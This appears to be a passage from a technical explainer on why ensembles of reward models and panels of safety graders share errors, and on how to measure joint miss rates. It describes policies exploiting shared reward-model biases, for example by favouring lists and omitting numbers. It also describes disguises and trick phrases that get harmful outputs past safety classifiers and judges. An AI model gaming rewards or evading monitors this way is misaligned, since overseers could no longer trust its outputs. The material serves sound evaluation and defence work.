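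The researchers also identified five changes in the policy's outputs that ensembles failed to stop because all the members rewarded them. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

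Reward models with different pretraining seeds learned to reward lists, even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training can push a policy towards those answers.

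### Averaging more reward models

Suppose a reward model's error has three independent parts, with a variance of 3 from the preference data, 3 from pretraining and 4 from fine-tuning. Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces only the parts that differ between its members. Using different pretraining seeds therefore lets averaging reduce the pretraining part, but the part from the shared preference data remains.

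| Reward models in the average | Preference data | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Five, same pretraining | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Five, different pretraining | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited, different pretraining | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The remaining error does more harm when the answer is chosen from more candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if errors are normally distributed, the score of the answer chosen by best-of-*K* selection exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is the error variance of the ensemble's mean. The formula leaves out any constant error that applies to every answer. With 32 candidates, the limit is 8.3 points for the single reward model in the table, 5.5 for five with different pretraining and 4.6 for an unlimited number. With 1,024 candidates, the limit for the unlimited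 ensemble rises to 6.4.

Developers could make the reward models in an ensemble more varied by using different base models. But Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. Developers therefore have a practical reason to build every reward model on the policy's own base model, even though this makes shared errors more likely.

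Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the true performance of a policy trained with it converges on that of a policy trained with the models' expected score. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* reward models. If the expected score equals true quality, the policy approaches the best one that the training objective allows, but adding more models does not remove any bias in the expected score.

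The proof makes three main assumptions. The reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs with different seeds. All scores, including the true ones, stay within fixed limits. And training finds the policy that best balances a high score against staying close to the original policy. The weight on staying close is λ, and the best policy is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ)

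Suppose a policy can give a safe answer, whose true score is 1, or an unsafe one, whose true score is 0. It initially gives the unsafe answer 10% of the time. Suppose also that every reward model in an infinitely large ensemble overrates the unsafe answer by 2 points, and that each model makes individual errors that average out across the ensemble.

| λ | Unsafe answers, no shared error | Unsafe answers, shared error of 2 points |
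|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 86% |

Lowering λ makes an accurate ensemble safer and a biased one more dangerous, and adding reward models with the same bias changes nothing. These effects may be weaker in real training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training methods fell well short of the theoretical optimum, although best-of-*n* selection came close. They did not test ensembles. The theorem doesn't directly cover a hand-picked ensemble of reward models from different companies, because those are not random draws from one training process. Averaging such models would still leave any error they all make.

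### Does disagreement signal uncertainty?

Many developers use disagreement within an ensemble to measure how uncertain a score is. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, calls ensembles the most common approach to estimating uncertainty in reward models. Developers use the estimates to lower or discard uncertain scores during training, or to choose which pairs people should label next.

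Penalizing disagreement among reward models protects against errors that only some of them make, but it can steer the policy towards errors that they all make. Suppose three reward models all score a harmful answer at 5, while they score a good answer at 8, 6 and 4. The good answer has the higher mean, 6 against 5. Subtracting the standard deviation from each mean lowers the good answer's score to 4 but leaves the harmful answer's at 5, so the policy learns to prefer the harmful answer.

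*RewardUQ* measures how often an ensemble of reward models is confidently wrong. It puts an interval around each answer's mean score, with a width proportional to the standard deviation of the members' scores, and counts a ranking as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. If every member gives the same wrong scores, the intervals have no width and the wrong ranking counts as confident.

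The design of an ensemble can make such errors more likely. To save computing power, many developers use a single pretrained language model and train only a small scoring component for each member. All the components then work from the same internal representation of the answer. If that representation doesn't distinguish a disguised harmful answer from a harmless one, none of the members can. *RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point had the largest effect on performance, and recommended starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This may improve results on ordinary test data, but members that all start from one reward model could inherit its mistakes.

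A 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that this was because the ensemble's members shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with the same pretraining overrate the same outputs, which is consistent with that explanation.

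Rising disagreement during training is still a good reason to inspect the policy's outputs, because in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment disagreement grew as the policy moved away from ordinary data. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that training is going well. The researchers found the shared preference for lists by counting lists in the policy's replies and comparing the count with the preference data. A developer can run the same check on length, copying or apologies, but has to think of the right feature first.

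## What tolerance can be set when graders are not independent?

A developer can set a tolerance for the joint miss rate, the share of unsafe outputs that every grader passes. Because joint misses produce no disagreement, the developer has to count them among outputs already known to be unsafe. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such outputs. Several methods can lower the rate or make it easier to measure, but all depend on evidence from outside the panel.

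### Choosing a limit

Suppose two graders screen a model's outputs, and an output reaches the user only if both pass it. If each grader misses 20% of unsafe outputs and their errors are independent, both miss 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the rate at which both miss rises to 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.39, or about 10%.

The 0.39 comes from Kohli's judges, who compared pairs of sentences and did not grade safety. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports figures for judges that had to block dangerous actions proposed by AI agents. Two judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% expected from independent errors, which implies a correlation of 0.43. Across six pairs of judges, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.60. For graders that each miss 20%, that range would mean a joint miss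 rate of 6% to 14%, so a developer should measure the joint miss rate of its own graders instead of using a correlation from another study.

The limit on the joint miss rate should depend on how much harm would get through. At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate of one violation in 2,150 outputs, a million outputs contain about 465 violations. A joint miss rate of 10% would let through about 47 of them, and a rate of 1% about five. A developer who could accept five would set the limit at 1%. For a more dangerous kind of output, even one might be too many.

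False flags need their own limit, because a panel that flags every output never misses an unsafe one. If two graders each wrongly flag 10% of safe outputs, a panel that counts a flag from either grader wrongly flags 19% when their errors are independent and about 15% when the correlation between their errors is 0.39.

### How many cases a check needs

If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no joint misses among *n* unsafe outputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer who finds no joint misses among *n* unsafe outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

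| Limit on the joint miss rate | Unsafe outputs needed with no joint misses | With one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good panel can fail such a test. If the true joint miss rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of containing at least one joint miss. A larger sample that allows a few joint misses gives a good panel a better chance of passing. The developer has to fix the sample size and the number of misses allowed beforehand, because adding cases until the panel passes would weaken the guarantee.

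A random sample of traffic would need about 640,000 outputs to include 299 violations at OpenAI's harassment rate, so the cases will usually have to come from other sources, such as user reports or deliberate attacks. They also have to be distinct. A panel that misses one version of an output will probably miss others, so thirty outputs reworded ten times each count as far fewer than 300 cases.

The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. If a disguise that fools every grader accounts for one case in 300 during testing but one in ten after release, the rate will rise to at least 10%. A developer can set a separate limit for each serious topic or known disguise, but each 1% limit needs its own 300 cases.

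### Checking the cases where graders agree

Many review processes send people only the outputs on which graders disagree. Suppose two graders have the error rates above, a correlation of 0.39 for both kinds of error, and 1,000 outputs to grade, of which 100 are unsafe. If people resolve the disagreements and the developer accepts every agreed verdict, the labels will be wrong for 10 unsafe outputs that both graders missed and 41 safe outputs that both flagged. Measured against those labels, each grader will appear to miss about 7% of unsafe outputs when it misses 20%. Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

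In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 4,529 replies from AI tutors to students who were pressing them to accept a mistake. A reply failed if the tutor gave in. The judges disagreed on 530 replies, and the researchers classed 520 of these as failures. The researchers also rechecked 98 replies that both judges had passed and classed 10 of them as failures.

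The published counts imply that both judges passed about 3,900 replies. If a tenth of those were actually failures, both judges missed about 400 failures, and the true failure rate was around 23%, not the reported 14%. Only 98 replies were rechecked, so the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 29%. Tact and giving in can also look alike, so some of the 10 reversals may reflect a stricter standard rather than a clear mistake by the judges.

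Other audits found far fewer errors. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), language models checked the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark for defects, and people then reviewed 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of checking had agreed. They changed two labels, both of which had wrongly reported a defect. The paper estimates that about 0.85% of the agreed labels are wrong but does not treat this as an upper bound, since categories with no observed errors may still contain some. A full human audit of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, changed only five of 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels, only one of them from safe to unsafe. But it also changed 165 labels describing the type of risk, failure or harm. An automated pipeline had synthesised the benchmark's transcripts, so their overall labels were probably easier to get right than labels for ordinary outputs.

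When violations are rare, finding none in a sample of outputs that every grader passed may reveal little about how often the graders all miss the same violation. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, and people find nothing unsafe in 300 outputs that every grader passed. They can conclude that less than about 1% of passed outputs are unsafe, but that would be roughly true even if the graders had missed every violation. Such samples are still useful for discovering new kinds of mistake, and the developer can add examples of these to the collection of known unsafe outputs.

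### Why models can't supply the reference labels

Labelling hundreds of cases is expensive, so some developers use a panel of stronger models to produce the reference labels. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges the Judges?* for C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 first labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. When they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the label. Three safety experts then reviewed part of each group without seeing the models' labels.

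| Verdicts of the first three models | Provisional label | Share that experts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | The shared verdict | 20% |
| Two against one | Opus 4.8's verdict | 40% |
| All differ | Opus 4.8's verdict | 80% |

When the experts reviewed a response, their label replaced the models' label. Most of the review effort went to visible disagreements, and four-fifths of the unanimous labels came from the models alone. Suppose all three models passed 100 unsafe responses. The experts would correct about 20, and the other 80 would stay labeled "safe" in the benchmark. A grader that caught those 80 would be scored as making 80 false flags, while a grader that also passed them would be scored as correct.

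The paper acknowledges that its review can miss errors the labelling models share. None of those models is among the seven safety classifiers the paper tests, so no classifier is checked against its own labels. But this doesn't make the labels independent of the classifiers, because different models can make the same mistakes.

The expert review could supply much of the missing evidence. If 30,000 responses had unanimous labels, the experts would have reviewed about 6,000 of them, enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. The paper doesn't report how often the experts overturned a unanimous label. Readers would need that rate for the "safe" labels to estimate joint misses.

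*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses unanimity more cautiously, to find test questions whose official answer may be wrong. It flags a question when three models agree on a different answer. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance. The paper therefore treats the flagged questions as a list for people to check.

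Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a grader's measured error rates for these errors, but the correction requires the human reviewers' error rates and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. A disguise that fools both the reviewers and the grader would break that assumption. Reviewers are less likely to be fooled if they can see information the graders can't about how the output was produced, such as the attack behind it.

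### Modelling what the judges share

*CARE* tries to remove shared errors using only the judges' scores. It assumes that each score depends on the output's true quality and on a few hidden influences, such as length. It separates relationships between particular judges' scores from broader patterns across many judges, then extracts hidden factors from the broader patterns. It then has to identify which factor is quality.

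By default, the method takes the factor that explains the most shared variation to be quality. This works if the judges respond to quality more than to anything else, but if a shared mistake influences them most, the method will treat the mistake as quality. The paper suggests using a small set of human-rated outputs when the default may be wrong.

*CARE* presents one version of its method for numerical scores (SVD) and another for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences (Tensor), and tests them on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. Two of the datasets are relevant to safety. In CivilComments, the judges decide whether an online comment is toxic, and in PKU-SAFER, they decide which of two responses is safer.

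| Method | Accuracy on CivilComments | Accuracy on PKU-SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Simple average | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Best other method | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9% | 73.1% |

CARE-SVD made over 25% fewer errors than a majority vote on toxicity. On safer responses, the same version did slightly worse than a majority vote, and neither version beat the best existing method. A developer would need labelled cases to know which version to use. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the method reduced misses or false flags.

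The researchers also tried wrong answers containing short phrases that trick judges into accepting them. A majority vote accepted 67% of the answers with one phrase, and CARE-Tensor accepted none. When the trick was a single punctuation mark, the rate fell only from 58% to 50%. The method can correct some shared errors very well, but a developer can't assume that it will correct a new one.

### Adding a different kind of grader

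A grader that works differently may make different mistakes. Yang's study included a rule-based filter, which compares each action with 174 text patterns and doesn't use a language model. The filter missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same seven of 560 actions (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. That is a quarter of the rate at which two judges both missed an action, even though the filter was less accurate than either judge.

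Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the graders' errors are independent, because the data are too limited. With seven joint misses in 560 cases, the true joint miss rate could be as high as about 2.3%. The filter's developers had also used two of the three sets of actions to tune or extend its rules. The third set had 87 actions in areas the rules didn't target, such as cloud computing, and the filter missed 53% of them. If two graders' errors are independent, one that misses half of all violations can at best halve the other's misses. No one in the study tried to evade the filter, as a real attacker would.

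Adding rules for cloud computing cut the filter's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A developer should therefore judge an additional grader by how many joint misses it removes, not by its accuracy alone.

Kohli's estimates suggest that human graders' errors overlap less than language models' errors do, but people can't read millions of outputs. Their time is probably best spent on categories where stress tests have shown that every automated grader fails.

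### Stress tests

In a stress test, someone edits outputs so that the right verdict is known in advance. This can supply unsafe cases that are rare in ordinary traffic. RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues built, automates much of the work. One language model edits the outputs, another checks whether each edit had the intended effect, and people can accept, correct or reject the results.

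Tests with the harness revealed serious weaknesses in the judges. In one test, the editing model rewrote responses from FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety, to reverse the correct verdict. The four judges gave the right verdict on only 30% to 70% of the rewritten responses. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original responses, but they suggest that a judge can do well on a benchmark without recognising what makes its responses unsafe.

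In the tests on AI agents' transcripts, the best panel of three judges missed two of 16 planted violations, as did three of the four individual judges. Even if the panel had caught all 16, its true miss rate could have been as high as 17%. A developer would need a much larger set to check a strict limit, and producing it takes human work. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the editing model's safeguards interfered.

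C-SafeQA is effectively a much larger stress test, with 21 ways of disguising a harmful request. Across all the disguised requests, the seven classifiers each caught between 23% and 64% of unsafe responses. One disguise asks for text in which the first characters of the lines spell out a harmful phrase. No classifier caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses to this disguise, so at least 72% must have gotten past both classifiers in any pair. A developer could send all text of this kind to human reviewers. A good result on a stress test is evidence only about the disguises it includes.

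### When the grader or the graded model changes

A joint miss rate applies to particular versions of the graders and of the model they grade. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with the next larger or newer model on four general datasets. Only one of six upgrades, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. A new version of a grader is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

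Safety verdicts can change more sharply. In Yang's study of agent actions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged four of the 379 harmless ones. In a later run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. An older set of verdicts, recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6 but using different instructions, had 38 misses and six false flags, so the prompt or other settings probably matter as well as the model version. Still, in each full collection, two judges shared many more errors with each other than a judge shared with the filter.

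A grader can also change without the developer's knowledge. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, the provider's service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model answered each call. Developers should save that field and rerun their tests whenever it changes.

After changing a grader, the developer can retest with little work by reusing the labelled outputs. A change in the graded model requires more work, because the new model may produce different kinds of unsafe output and people have to label a fresh set. In either case, the developer should keep some labelled cases out of everyday use, because repeated adjustments may otherwise tune the graders to the test.

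### Routing cases and releasing models

A developer who uses graders to decide which outputs people review needs a strict limit on joint misses, because those outputs reach users without review. The table compares two rules for the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, again with an error correlation of 0.39.

| Outputs sent to people | Number reviewed | Unsafe outputs passed without review | Safe outputs blocked without review |
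|---|---|---|---|
| Those on which the graders disagree | 118 | 10 | 41 |
| Those that either grader flags | 229 | 10 | 0 |

The second rule nearly doubles the reviewers' work and prevents wrongful blocking, but it catches none of the joint misses. To reduce those, the developer has to lower the graders' flagging thresholds, add a grader that makes different mistakes, or send whole categories to human reviewers.

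*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled cases to set a cut-off on a single judge's uncertainty, above which the judge gives no verdict and refers the case to a person. The developer can then be confident that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit. But this limit covers misses and false flags together. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that passes everything with low uncertainty is wrong only 1% of the time and would satisfy a 5% limit. For rare violations, the developer needs a separate limit on the share of unsafe outputs that the judge passes with low uncertainty.

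One judge in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The 1.4% rate is appropriate only if people will review every action the judge refers to them before it takes place.

A developer can accept a higher joint miss rate if it is well measured and the release decision is based on the model's overall violation rate. The correction that Feng and colleagues use for one grader also works for a panel treated as a single grader. Suppose a panel flags outputs from a new model, and people confirm 90 violations per 100,000 outputs. If the panel misses 10% of violations, the true rate is 100 per 100,000.

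The remaining uncertainty depends on how many known unsafe outputs the developer used to measure the joint miss rate. With 30 joint misses among 300 cases, the true violation rate is probably between 97 and 105 per 100,000, ignoring chance variation in the 90 confirmed violations. With 3 among 30, the range is 92 to 122. If the limit for release is 110, the model passes with the larger set, but the result is inconclusive with the smaller one.
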